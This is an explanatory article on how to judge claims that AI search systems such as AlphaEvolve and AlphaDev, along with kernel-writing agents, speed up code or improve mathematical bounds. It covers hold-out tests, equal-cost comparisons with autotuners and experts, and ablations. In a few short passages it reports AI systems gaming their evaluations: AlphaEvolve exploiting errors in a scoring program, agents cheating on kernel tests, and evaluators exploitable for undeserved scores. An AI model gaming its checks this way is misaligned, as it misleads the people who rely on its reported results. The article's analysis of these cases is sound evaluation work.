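A kernel that takes 30% less time on a favoured shape and 10% more on others saves time overall only if the favoured shape took more than a quarter of the old running time. At a 40% share, the total running time falls by 6%, but if users' habits change and the share drops to 20%, the total rises by 2%. If the two percentages describe speed instead, as 1.30× and 0.90×, the break-even share is 32.5%.

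A shape's share of running time can differ from its share of requests. If requests with the favoured shape take 1 millisecond each and the others take 4, the favoured shape has to make up 57% of requests to account for a quarter of the running time.

It is often better to keep both kernels and choose between them by input shape, so that the new one runs only where it is faster. The saving is then 0.30·p, minus the small overhead of choosing. With p at 0.25, that is up to 7.5%, whereas using the new kernel alone would save nothing.

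### A hold-out test plan

A team that wants to know how far a gain extends can follow six steps.

1. Set some cases aside before the search begins. The best source is a record of real use, preferably including a later period, with some awkward sizes that don't divide evenly into blocks. Once anyone has used these cases to choose between candidates, the team needs new ones for the final test.
2. Vary the data as well as the shape. *KernelGenBench* combines different shapes, number formats and memory layouts, and a kernel has to be correct on every combination. This can also expose kernels that crash on unfamiliar sizes. For training methods, the held-out cases should include larger models, because the advantage of the best optimizers shrank as models grew.
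3. Test every type of machine that will run the program, and time the baseline again on each.
4. Report the worst case beside the average. When Sharma and colleagues chose one setting per matrix size for the best average across GPUs, it kept 90% of the best possible speed on average and 60% in the worst case. When they chose for the best worst case, the figures were 88% and 70%. A service with strict time limits would probably prefer the second choice.
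5. Measure memory use and numerical error in the same runs as speed. A program that stores more intermediate results may be faster alone but leave a server with less room for other requests, and one that rounds more may be too inaccurate for some users.
6. Repeat the tests after software upgrades. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) points out that new versions of PyTorch and Nvidia's software can change which library kernels the baseline uses and how fast they run. Even a browser setting can matter. When Sharma and colleagues switched one of Chrome's security checks on or off, settings tuned for the other mode fell 26% to 30% short of the best possible speed on the same GPU.

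## Asking whether ordinary tuning or engineering would have found it

Even if a new program beats a well-tuned baseline on every machine and workload that matters, AI may have contributed little, because an engineer or an older kind of automatic search might have found the same gain. AI's contribution is the new program's improvement over the best result another method would have reached with the same money and time.

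Suppose an AI search cuts a kernel's time from 10 milliseconds to 7, a speedup of 1.43×. If an automatic tuner would have reached 8 milliseconds on the same budget and an expert 7.5, the AI's contribution is

t_rival / t_AI = 7.5 / 7 = 1.07×

Sometimes ordinary tuning or engineering would have found the same improvement later. If an expert would have reached the same 7 milliseconds six months later, AI contributed six months of savings. It also matters whether anyone *would* have done the work, not just whether they could have, because known improvements can go unused for years.

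### The rivals

An autotuner runs many versions of a program and keeps the fastest. ATLAS, a library from the late 1990s, does this for matrix multiplication during installation. OpenTuner works on any program with adjustable settings and runs several search methods side by side, giving more trials to the ones that find improvements. Triton's tuner times a list of settings that the programmer supplies and stores the best one for each input shape. TVM, a compiler for neural networks, at first needed experts to write templates with gaps for its tuner to fill. A later tuner for TVM, Ansor, builds candidate programs itself from a description of the calculation and uses a statistical model to predict which are worth timing.

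An ordinary compiler is even quicker to try, since it applies its rules in seconds or minutes. Program synthesis instead builds a program from single instructions, either by searching possible sequences or by giving a solver the requirements as logical constraints. It can sometimes prove that no shorter program exists, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length.

The most flexible alternative to AI search is to have an expert work on the problem for a few weeks. An expert can change the whole method, but is expensive and usually has other work.

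### Tile sizes and a TPU circuit

AlphaEvolve's 23% kernel speedup over the existing hand-written rule came from a new rule for choosing tile sizes. In the AlphaEvolve paper, Novikov and colleagues explain that engineers could either write such a rule by hand or autotune each input shape, but they give no speed for autotuning. Exhaustive tuning would have matched or beaten the new rule on speed, apart from timing noise, because it tries every valid tile size, including the one the rule picks.

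The team argues that autotuning interrupts research because engineers have to tune again whenever a shape changes. The WebGPU kernel in the previous section had 1,737 valid settings. If compiling each one takes 5 seconds and timing it takes 50 runs of a millisecond, tuning one shape takes about 2.4 hours on one chip. That would be too slow for a researcher who changes the model several times a day, but trivial before a training run that uses the same shapes for weeks. The new rule avoids this delay because it works immediately on shapes nobody has tuned. The team developed it on half of the shapes they had collected from users and tested it on the other half. For the longest training runs, though, a tuner might have achieved some or all of the saving.

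Novikov and colleagues chose AlphaEvolve's rule for scheduling in Google's data centres over one from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. They preferred AlphaEvolve's rule because it performed better and engineers could read and debug it, but they don't report how much better it performed.

The weakest case for AI's contribution is a circuit in Google's TPU. AlphaEvolve edited the circuit's description in Verilog, a language for designing chips, and removed some unnecessary bits. TPU designers checked the change, and Google integrated it into an upcoming chip. Novikov and colleagues present this as help with hardware design in the 2025 announcement, but they add in the paper that the synthesis tools, which later turn the Verilog into logic gates, had "independently caught" the same improvement. The finished chip would therefore probably have been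 just as small and efficient without AlphaEvolve.

They reply that AlphaEvolve made the improvement early in the design process, in the source code, but they don't say how much time this saved. Making it early can be useful because engineers then simulate and revise a simpler circuit. In the 2026 review, Novikov and colleagues quote Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean on a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next TPU. That sounds more substantial than removing spare bits, but the review doesn't identify the circuit or compare it with what the usual design tools would have produced.

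### Short sorts on a notebook computer

Most of AlphaDev's 70% time saving on short lists came from replacing code that had branches, an idea conventional research had reached years earlier. In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015) generated branchless code from sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons and swaps. They found that quicksort ran significantly faster when it used this code for short lists. Any competent engineer could have made the switch in LLVM's library, but it still had its old routines in 2022, when AlphaDev's team submitted theirs.

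In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) searched without machine learning for sorting programs as short as AlphaDev's. Their search tracks what each partial program does to every possible order of the input (six orders for three numbers, 24 for four). It repeatedly extends the partial program that looks closest to finished. It drops any program that has overwritten one of the numbers or has the same effect as a program already on its list. In the fastest setting, it also drops programs that leave more distinct orders to sort out than the best program one instruction shorter.

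| Search | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ullrich and Hack, fastest setting | 0.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 11 minutes |
| AlphaDev, reinforcement learning | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | 17.5 hours |
| AlphaDev team's random search | 0.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 5.8 hours |

Ullrich and Hack used a notebook computer, while DeepMind's reported times come from a large number of TPU cores. DeepMind's own random search, a conventional method, was faster than reinforcement learning at these three sizes, though it had the advantage of altering an existing program.

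Ullrich and Hack found all 5,602 of the shortest programs for sorting three numbers and timed them. Each has 11 instructions, or 17 counting the six that load and store the numbers, which is the same length as AlphaDev's program. The slowest took almost twice as long as the fastest, so instruction count is a poor guide to speed here. The fastest took 13% less time than AlphaDev's program when run alone and 4% less when used inside quicksort, though choosing the best of 5,602 timings may exaggerate the difference.

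A two-week exhaustive search proved that a program using only moves, comparisons and conditional moves needs at least 20 instructions to sort four numbers, or 28 with loading and storing. This explains why AlphaDev couldn't shorten the human-written program.

Ordinary engineering also produced code about as fast as AlphaDev's. Ullrich and Hack wrote a simple routine for sorting three numbers that relies on the compiler to produce good instructions. It took 6.6 milliseconds in their standalone test, compared with 6.7 for AlphaDev's. It took about 1% less time than AlphaDev's inside quicksort and about 2% more inside mergesort.

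Not every standard tool would have found these programs. Ullrich and Hack tried several kinds of solver, planning software and Stoke, an established random search. Some handled three numbers, and one constraint solver needed only 0.9 seconds. But the same solver took four minutes when they described the problem differently, and most others never finished. None found a correct program for four numbers, even with a week and a terabyte of memory. The search that succeeded relied on shortcuts designed for sorting. Ullrich and Hack presented it at a conference in March 2025, almost two years after AlphaDev showed that shorter programs existed. Conventional search could have found AlphaDev's programs in 2023, but there is no sign that anyone was about to do it.

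Engineers with a different idea could do better still. mimicry's *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023), a company report published three months after AlphaDev's paper, describes a method that works out where each number belongs and then moves them all at once. People proposed this approach, and the company's search tool found some of the details. The four-number version, which uses instructions that handle several numbers together, took 1.09 nanoseconds, against 2.62 for AlphaDev's. AlphaDev couldn't have found it because DeepMind had not given it those instructions. mimicry reasonably suspects that AlphaDev might have found something similar if it had. So an AI search can be limited to a fixed set of options, just like an autotuner.

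### Gains outside a tuner's menu

Language models have an advantage over tuners because they can rewrite any part of a program. In the encryption work by Gorantala and colleagues, the largest gain came from deleting an unnecessary conversion between number formats. A tuner that varied block sizes would have kept the conversion and found the best block size for it. An expert who read the code closely might have deleted it, so this gain is good evidence that a tuner would have missed the improvement but weaker evidence that an expert would have.

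The Amazon system in *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes much further, starting with a plain PyTorch program and no example kernels. For each problem, one model reads a record of earlier attempts and assigns new directions to other agents. The finished kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines, and most use features specific to Nvidia's newest chips. In one search, the speedup over the benchmark's baseline rose from 6.25× to 27.36× over 270 steps, although 76 of those steps had no benefit or slowed the kernel. Some slower kernels had a new structure that later proved better, and a search that only refined the fastest kernel so far would have discarded them.

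In Amazon's own tests, the kernels were on average 11.2 times as fast as programs from PyTorch's compiler. Part of that speedup came from a higher clock speed than the official benchmark allows, and correcting for it leaves about 9.4×. That is far more than most compilers could be expected to gain from better settings. However, Qu and colleagues ran the compiler in its default mode. Comparing the kernels with its slower mode, which also autotunes, would show the contribution of AI more clearly. They also ran over a thousand agents at once, so a comparison at equal cost could have used a sizeable team of engineers.

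### Engineering time

Even when an expert would have found the same program, AI may have found it with less labour. DeepMind says its kernel work took days of automated search instead of weeks or months of engineering. It also says in the 2026 review that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better cache replacement policies, the rules for what to discard when a cache is full, where earlier work had taken people months.

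Two days of computing and months of work are different kinds of cost. A fair account would include the time people spent building the simulator, collecting test data and checking the result:

labour saved = expert's time − (set-up + supervision + review)

If an expert needs 60 working days, and setting up and reviewing the search takes 15, the company saves 45 days of labour, however fast the search runs. Google hasn't published these figures for the cache policies. The two-day search may also have depended on a simulator and data produced during the earlier months of work.

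The search itself can be cheap. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, used GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model even then, to write policies for storage caches. They ran eight searches, each on a recording of requests to one machine. Each search produced 500 candidates in 20 rounds, with the two best so far serving as examples for the next round. Every winner matched or beat all fourteen existing policies they tried on the same recording.

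The paper's title is premature. The human-designed policy GDSF still had the best average over all the recordings in each of two collections, and the best AI-written policy came second in both. An operator with one stable workload might do better with a custom policy, but the winners' scores on their own recordings come from the same data that the search used. The fourteen policies used for comparison also didn't include an older policy with its constants tuned for 500 trials on the same recording. That would be an obvious comparison to add, because Dwivedula and colleagues' printed winning program is full of such constants, including 20 points for each earlier request and a penalty of 25 for large objects.

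### Kernel contests

The FlashInfer contest at the MLSys 2026 conference compared many teams on the same kernels and the same type of Nvidia chip. FlashInfer is a library of kernels for running language models. According to *AI-Assisted Gated DeltaNet Optimization on NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026), the submitted agent had to produce the kernel by itself in one category, and people and agents could work together in the other. Neither category was for people working without AI, so the contest can't show how far AI was ahead of unaided experts.

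*SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how little kernel code people now need to write. The team won three awards from a field of 245 submissions without writing or editing a line of kernel code. For Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to standard attention that needs less compute, they came first among autonomous agents and second in the assisted category, where a person typically gave their agent one sentence about what to try next. The categories were ranked separately, so the placings don't show whether the autonomous kernel was faster than the assisted one. The team also doesn't report the hours or fees behind its entries.

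The speedups vary by kernel. For Gated DeltaNet, the organizers measured speed against a simple reference program, so a high score doesn't prove that a kernel beat FlashInfer's. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports a more informative result for another kernel, which sends each word to a few specialized parts of a model. The team's agent-written version ran 1.71× as fast as FlashInfer's, according to official results that the organizers emailed to them. The best listed score in the assisted category was 1.68×.

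The best comparison with expert work came after the contest. In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave a general coding agent, usually running Claude Fable 5.1, a short prompt for each input shape. The agent had to write a kernel at least 1.2 times as fast as the existing one, without looking at the existing kernel's code, and build its own tests. Its kernels beat the human-maintained libraries on eight of the ten operations compared, with average speedups between 1.14× and 2.34×. On one of the other two, they were slightly slower, at 0.99× the library's speed.

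The agent's clear loss was on the forward pass of FlashAttention-4, the latest in a series of attention kernels that experts have redesigned for each generation of chips. Its kernels reached only 0.77× the speed of FlashAttention-4, plausibly because experts had put unusual effort into that kernel. Beating it isn't beyond AI, since a specialized Nvidia agent, AVO, had reached 1.18× on the same operation.

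The comparison favours the agent in one respect, because it wrote a separate kernel for each shape while a library has to serve many. An expert optimizing for only one shape might also beat the library. Chen and colleagues estimate that leading experts spend weeks or months on a fast kernel, and they gave each agent run 24 hours in their longer comparison between models. Many companies couldn't hire such an expert, so for them the existing library is the realistic alternative to the agent.

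Agents may help people with little experience the most. Modular, which sells AI software, describes a conference talk in which Mark Saroufim showed beginners using agents to write kernels good enough to place near the top of competitive hackathons. Saroufim also showed agents cheating on the tests.

### A comparison at equal cost

A team can run its own comparison on a kernel it uses. The main requirement is one budget that covers everything:

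budget = hours of labour × wage + chip-hours × price + model fees

This example gives each method $2,000, assuming $100 an hour for an engineer and $2 for a GPU:

| Method | Engineer | GPU | Model fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autotuner | 4 hours | 800 hours | none |
| AI agent | 4 hours | 24 hours | $1,552 |
| Expert | 19 hours | 50 hours | none |

1. Set aside half of the input shapes for the final test. Include the compiler with its tuning mode on as a fourth, nearly free method.
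2. Give every method the same starting program, correctness tests and permitted error. The engineer's hours for the agent include writing the prompt and reading the finished code. The JustGoal prompt is a good starting point because it is short and makes the agent check its answers against a slow but exact program.
3. Record the best correct program after 10%, 50% and 100% of the budget. In Amazon's search, the first 2% of the candidates produced 81% of the total gain, so a comparison only at the end could hide that a much cheaper search was nearly as good.
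4. Time the winners again on the reserved shapes, and divide the best rival's time by the AI program's. If the team runs the agent three times and keeps the best kernel, all three runs count towards the budget.

Equal running time is not a good substitute for equal use of resources. When Qu and colleagues gave their model-guided search and a conventional tree search the same time, the model-guided search did better on 35 of 38 problems. It had made 2.4 times as many correct attempts, but the two methods chose about equally well per attempt.

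The autotuner may run out of settings to try long before it has spent $2,000. The team should then record the actual cost, because reaching nearly the same speed for $50 is a strong result. The expert, however, may need a larger budget, since 19 hours is barely enough to understand a difficult kernel. Four weeks would cost about $16,000 in wages, so a team that could spare an expert for that long should repeat the comparison at that budget and give the agent the same amount.

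## Dividing the credit between the search and the people who set it up

Even when an AI search finds a program that neither a tuner nor an expert would have reached on the same budget, the result has three sources: the people who prepared the search, the language model that wrote the candidates, and the search procedure that chose which earlier programs to give the model. Anyone who hopes to repeat the success needs to know how much each contributed to decide whether to spend money on a specialist, a better model or a more elaborate search.

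### What people supply

People usually make five choices before a search starts and a sixth when it ends.

| Choice | Example | How to test its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Which kernel or inequality to work on | Report every problem tried |
| Formulation | Which quantities a program may vary | Run the same search on the old formulation |
| Evaluator | What earns a better score | Change the score, then judge all winners by one final measure |
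| Seed program | Crude code or an expert's code | Start from an uninformative program |
| Hints | A known bound, a useful method | Remove them from the prompt |
| Result to report | The best of several runs | Report all the runs |

The tests for the formulation, evaluator, seed and hints are ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system and keep everything else the same, including the model and the budget. To measure the search procedure's contribution, a team can replace it with plain repeated sampling from the model. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) includes a clean ablation. Its agents write and run their own experiments between official evaluations, and a matched "No-analysis" version lacks only those experiments, so comparing the two isolates their effect.

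Ablations don't divide the credit into shares that add up to 100%. Suppose plain sampling with a poor formulation saves none of a program's running time. Switching to an elaborate search saves 2%, switching to a good formulation saves 1%, and doing both saves 10%. Removing the elaborate search then loses 9 percentage points and removing the good formulation loses 8, which makes 17 points of credit for a 10-point gain. Averaging over the two orders in which a team could add the parts gives the search (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5 points and the formulation (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5. These shares add up to 10, but the split is only a convention, because most of the gain came from having both parts.

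### Two simple baselines against an evolutionary pipeline

The most thorough test of the search procedure comes from Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They took nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each asks for a list of numbers that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible, such as the positions and sizes of 26 circles that fit in a square with the largest total radius. AlphaEvolve's code is closed, so they tested ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source pipeline from Sakana AI, against two much simpler methods:

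- Independent sampling asks the model for up to 2,000 programs with the same prompt and keeps the best.
- Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, then for 20 more, each time showing the model three random programs from the previous batch that ran successfully, with their scores. After ten batches it starts again from nothing. It never favours high-scoring programs when choosing what to show.

All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models, prompts with minimal expert knowledge and $20 in model fees per problem.

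| Problem (better direction) | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
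| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of distances, 16 points (lower) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Each count includes two ties. The simple methods also finished each problem in one to three hours, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can run many programs in parallel.

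Careless use of ShinkaEvolve is unlikely to explain the results. Risi works at Sakana, the company that developed ShinkaEvolve, one of its developers helped with the runs, and the researchers adjusted its settings because the defaults did worse. But they could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have decided some of the closer results. A $20 search is also short, and careful selection among earlier programs may help only later in a search.

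The kissing number is the clearest example of why generalizing is risky. It is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve reached 593, far more than the 438 it is compared with, but it probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so the gap can't be credited to its search procedure alone. Its users also helped the search by fixing the number of spheres and scoring each arrangement by its total overlap, which rewarded partial progress towards zero.

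In the AlphaEvolve team's ablation, results got worse without evolution. This doesn't necessarily contradict the new study, because the version without evolution was closer to independent sampling, the weaker of the two baselines, than to sequential sampling, which still shows the model earlier programs. Seeing earlier programs may therefore be useful even if an elaborate rule for choosing them adds little.

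Other comparisons mostly agree. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, cite a test of 30 fixed search strategies with equal budgets, in which none reliably beat a simple baseline across models and problems. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a search that broke ten records for $28 with one model call per round and no database of earlier programs, though people had supplied the targets, the verifier and a working seed solver. However, *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) credits AlphaEvolve's success partly to the system around the model, including its staged tests and varied database.

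None of the nine problems resembles production code. Gideoni and colleagues later added ten programming-contest problems that call for good heuristics, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of them. In ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling beat a specialized pipeline in six, but independent sampling did so in only two. These tasks are closer to practical programming, but the results don't show how the methods compare on a GPU kernel thousands of lines long.

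### Formulation and hints

ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing gives the best known total radius, recommends circles of different sizes with the larger ones near the centre, and names a library of optimization routines. When Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve with this prompt, all three runs reached the bound its developers had published. With a minimal prompt, only one of three did. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. If the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, there would be a one in five chance that all three runs with the usual prompt succeeded.

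The same advice made both baselines worse, lowering the total radius from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.6359 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. The researchers suspect that someone wrote the prompt to prevent the errors ShinkaEvolve typically makes. A comparison in which each system uses its own prompt therefore tests the prompts as well as the searches.

Changing the formulation had a larger effect. The uncertainty inequality limits how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform can both stop being negative. To get a good bound, a program builds a function from standard pieces called Hermite polynomials and adjusts how much of each to use. The AlphaEvolve paper allowed four pieces, and search within that formulation improved the bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. All three methods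 then improved the bound to 0.3482, a gain roughly 20 times as large.

However, mathematicians had already published a bound of 0.32831 and announced one of 0.3102, so 0.3482 was not a record. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve with a formulation from the paper that published the 0.32831 bound, in which the program chooses where the function touches zero. AlphaEvolve only matched 0.32831 with six such points, but reached 0.3216 when the researchers allowed twelve. This supports the view that the search space limits the result, though AlphaEvolve still had to search the larger space.

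Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and documented the failures too. Their paper therefore gives the total number of attempts, the kind of figure Davis had found missing from the original paper. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the remaining eight.

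Some of AlphaEvolve's improvements depended on a specific piece of human knowledge. In one problem, the goal is to find a small set of integers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, scored by the square of the set's size divided by n. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the known value of 2.6571 by itself. After the researchers gave it code for a classical construction, Singer difference sets, it reached 2.6390.

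A hint can help even if it contains no method. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid has a line through it whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set small. On a grid of q² points, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets that left out about q·log q points. The researchers then reran the experiment after telling AlphaEvolve that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, and it soon found such sets. For q = 10,201, ignoring constants, this raises the number of points left out from about 94,000 to about a million. The experiment is close to a proper ablation because only the hint changed.

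Georgiev and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve "always performed much better" when the user was an expert on the problem. They give no scores for matched experts and non-experts, so the claim rests on their experience. Their early mistakes support it. On the first problem they tried, they asked AlphaEvolve for a mathematical function directly, and it found irregular functions that exploited errors in the scoring program. They later asked it for programs that search for an answer within a time limit, and restricted the answers to simple step functions. With this setup, AlphaEvolve improved every earlier bound they tried it on in the same group of problems.

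### What the search adds

The record of a run can show what the search did after people had set it up. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and used a standard tuning method to adjust their constants, with only 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final best result. In one case, the run finished with a score of 0.521, while a tuned program from the middle of it reached 0.886.

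A tuner that uses little compute could therefore do most of what the late rounds of these searches did. But the tuner needed a program with a good structure to work on, which the model had written in the earlier rounds. Changes to a program's architecture were also more likely than other edits to improve its score, although the search made them less often than changes to constants.

Pelleriti and colleagues also found a lot of wasted effort. About 30% of the lines that a typical run added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier. The researchers also repeated the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs ten times each. The new programs typically recovered 76% of the original score but almost never had the same code. A published winner is therefore partly the result of luck, since the same prompt could have produced many other programs. All these runs had only 100 rounds, so they are weaker evidence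 about searches that use thousands of model outputs.

Researchers met the same difficulty several years ago in neural architecture search, the automated design of neural networks. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, picked designs at random and stopped training the weak ones early. Their best design had an error rate of 2.85% on a standard image test, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading and much more complicated method. The two methods were almost equal on a language test. Another leading method, DARTS, still did better than this simple search, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

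Random search did well because people had already filled the search space with good designs, as *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) points out. If one design in 20 is excellent, 50 random picks have a 92% chance of including at least one. If only one in 100,000 is excellent, the chance is 0.05%, and a method that learns from its earlier attempts has much more room to outperform random search. A later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), notes that in some studies random search does poorly on large spaces.

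Because a language model has been trained on a great deal of good code, the GPU kernels it samples are far better than random picks from the large space of possible kernels. A sophisticated search procedure probably adds more to these samples for some kernels than for others, and a company can measure the difference by comparing the search with plain sampling on the same budget.

### Discovery or instrument

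This evidence could mean that people make the real discovery when they find the right formulation, and the search only fills in the numbers. The uncertainty inequality fits this interpretation well, because mathematicians chose the pieces and any of three methods could then find the coefficients.

Evidence against elaborate pipelines doesn't count against AI, because both of Gideoni and colleagues' baselines relied on a language model to write every program. If plain sampling does as well as ShinkaEvolve, credit moves from the search procedure to the model and the setup, but not automatically to people. The model's quality can matter too. For an easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a model 15 to 30 times cheaper per token needed only about twice as many calls, which made it more cost-effective. But on Nikodym sets, it couldn't find the most elaborate constructions.

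On the other reading, the system is an instrument like a telescope, and it deserves credit for making a result possible even though someone has to point it. Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert working for a few months might have obtained any one of the results from the 67-problem project. The team got comparable results in a day or two, without being expert in many of the fields. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. In a statement published by Google DeepMind (2026), Tao says he values being able to test possible inequalities quickly for counterexamples.

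A search can also give people ideas. In one case, AlphaEvolve found a complicated construction of Nikodym sets in three dimensions. The researchers simplified it by hand, added probabilistic arguments, and got a result better than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous record. They deserve credit for the final theorem, but the search gave them a much better starting point.

The instrument view is more useful for judging practical significance, because a search tool saves money when it explores in two days a good formulation that people don't have time to explore. This view also limits what a company should expect from buying the tool. Engineers on Google's encryption project guided the search and repaired its correctness test, and a customer who buys the same tool doesn't get those engineers. Without an ablation of their contribution, the project's 2.5× speedup is a poor forecast of what another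 team would achieve.

### When models write the setup too

In 2026, researchers began to hand parts of the setup to the model. In *AgentDiscover*, a coding agent decides which earlier attempts to revisit, runs its own experiments and changes strategy when it gets stuck. On eleven mathematical and systems tasks, it matched or beat every published baseline that used the same model. Its results on seven past programming contests would also have placed it first among the human competitors. Because the agent is free to ignore fixed search rules, these results are consistent with the evidence that such rules add little.

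The evaluator, however, stayed fixed, and the agent could not change it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several evaluators from earlier studies could be exploited for undeserved scores, and corrected them before comparing results. This human contribution becomes more important as searches become more capable, because they are likely to find more of the flaws.

*FormuEvo* (2026) automates part of the formulation of planning problems, which must be written as equations before a standard solver can handle them. One problem can have many equivalent sets of equations, and the solver may be much faster on some than on others. An AI model proposes new versions, and the solver tests them on sample cases. People still provide the problem description, a template and the sample cases, but the model now helps choose the variables and constraints.

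Evaluators are harder to hand over because a bad one can make every later result look good. *Janus* (2026) is designed for problems where a real test takes a lot of resources, so the model writes substitutes that take far fewer. Janus uses real outcomes to set the constants in these substitutes and choose which ones to keep. *MEMENTO* (2026) instead has language models compare several evaluators on the same recorded trials and vote for the best, which then stays fixed for the main search. Janus's approach is safer because a real test can expose a mistake that similar models share and may repeat in a vote.

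If a model writes the formulation, the hints and the working evaluator, most of the credit that Georgiev and colleagues gave to expert users could pass to the model. People would still choose the goal and decide what counts as reaching it. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* argues that a result in mathematics needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert who certifies it. For a kernel or a scheduling rule, the equivalent is a final test on real work that the search never had access to. With such a test, a team could measure the value of its own experts by running the same search, at equal cost, on a formulation written by an expert and on one written by the model.

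## Verifying claims made from closed systems

Companies run most of these searches on private code, data and machines, so readers often have to judge claims without being able to repeat the tests. How much to believe depends mainly on the kind of claim. Anyone can check a multiplication scheme, even if the system that found it is secret, but claims about Google's data centres rely on measurements that only Google can make.

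### What an outsider can check

| Claim | What the outsider needs | What the check shows |
|---|---|---|
| A multiplication scheme or formal proof is correct | The scheme or the proof file | Whether it is correct |
| A program is faster | Both programs and some inputs | The speedup on the outsider's machine |
| A search system finds good programs | The system and its evaluator | How often it succeeds, and at what cost |
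| A company saves a percentage of its computing | The company's own records | The saving, if the records are complete |

A multiplication scheme is the easiest to check. Each matrix in a 4 × 4 multiplication has 16 entries, and so does the result, which gives 16³ = 4,096 combinations of an entry a from the first matrix, b from the second and c from the result. For every combination, a scheme with 48 multiplications has to satisfy

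Σ Lₛ(a) · Rₛ(b) · Pₛ(c) = 1 or 0, summed over s = 1 to 48

Here Lₛ(a) and Rₛ(b) are the coefficients of a and b in the scheme's multiplication number s, and Pₛ(c) is the weight of that product in c. The sum must be 1 for the 64 combinations in which the school method adds a·b to c, and 0 for all the others. A laptop can check this exactly in a moment.

Released code is the next best thing. Outsiders exposed Sakana's faulty speedups within two days because the company had published its kernels. If it had published only the average speedup, outsiders could have been suspicious but would have had no way to time the kernels themselves.

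### What Google published about AlphaEvolve

Google's claims for AlphaEvolve fall into all four rows of the table. For the mathematical results, Google released a notebook with the new constructions and code to verify them. The notebook covers only the cases in which AlphaEvolve beat the best known result, according to the accompanying page, *Results of AlphaEvolve*. Google released more for the later project on 67 problems. Google DeepMind's *alphaevolve repository of problems* contains the prompt, the verification code, the starting program and the final programs for many of the problems, but not AlphaEvolve's own code.

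The scheduling rule for Google's data centres is public too. Novikov and colleagues print it in full, and it takes only seven lines. If a job needs a share c of a machine's free processor time and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the scheduler favours the machine with the highest score. A machine on which the job would take 20% of both gets −2.4. If it would take 20% of the processor time and 60% of the memory, the score falls to −4.1.

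The paper doesn't include the rule that the new one replaced, and Google didn't release the simulator or the workload records used in the tests. Google has published job records from some of its clusters for 2019, so an outsider could try the new rule on those, but they would have to guess the old rule, and the result would apply to the jobs of 2019. For the Gemini kernel, the paper gives neither the new rule for tile sizes nor the matrix shapes. Google's description of its method is reassuring, especially the measurements after deployment, but outsiders can't check the 0.7% and 1% savings without the missing data.

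When Google announced AlphaEvolve, nobody outside the company could try it. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* that she would take the results "with a grain of salt" until a broader community had tested such systems. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) reports that any Google Cloud customer can now run AlphaEvolve on their own code, with the evaluator on their own machines. Customers can find out whether the tool works for them without showing their evaluator to Google or anyone else, so a speedup that a customer announces may be as hard to check as Google's own.
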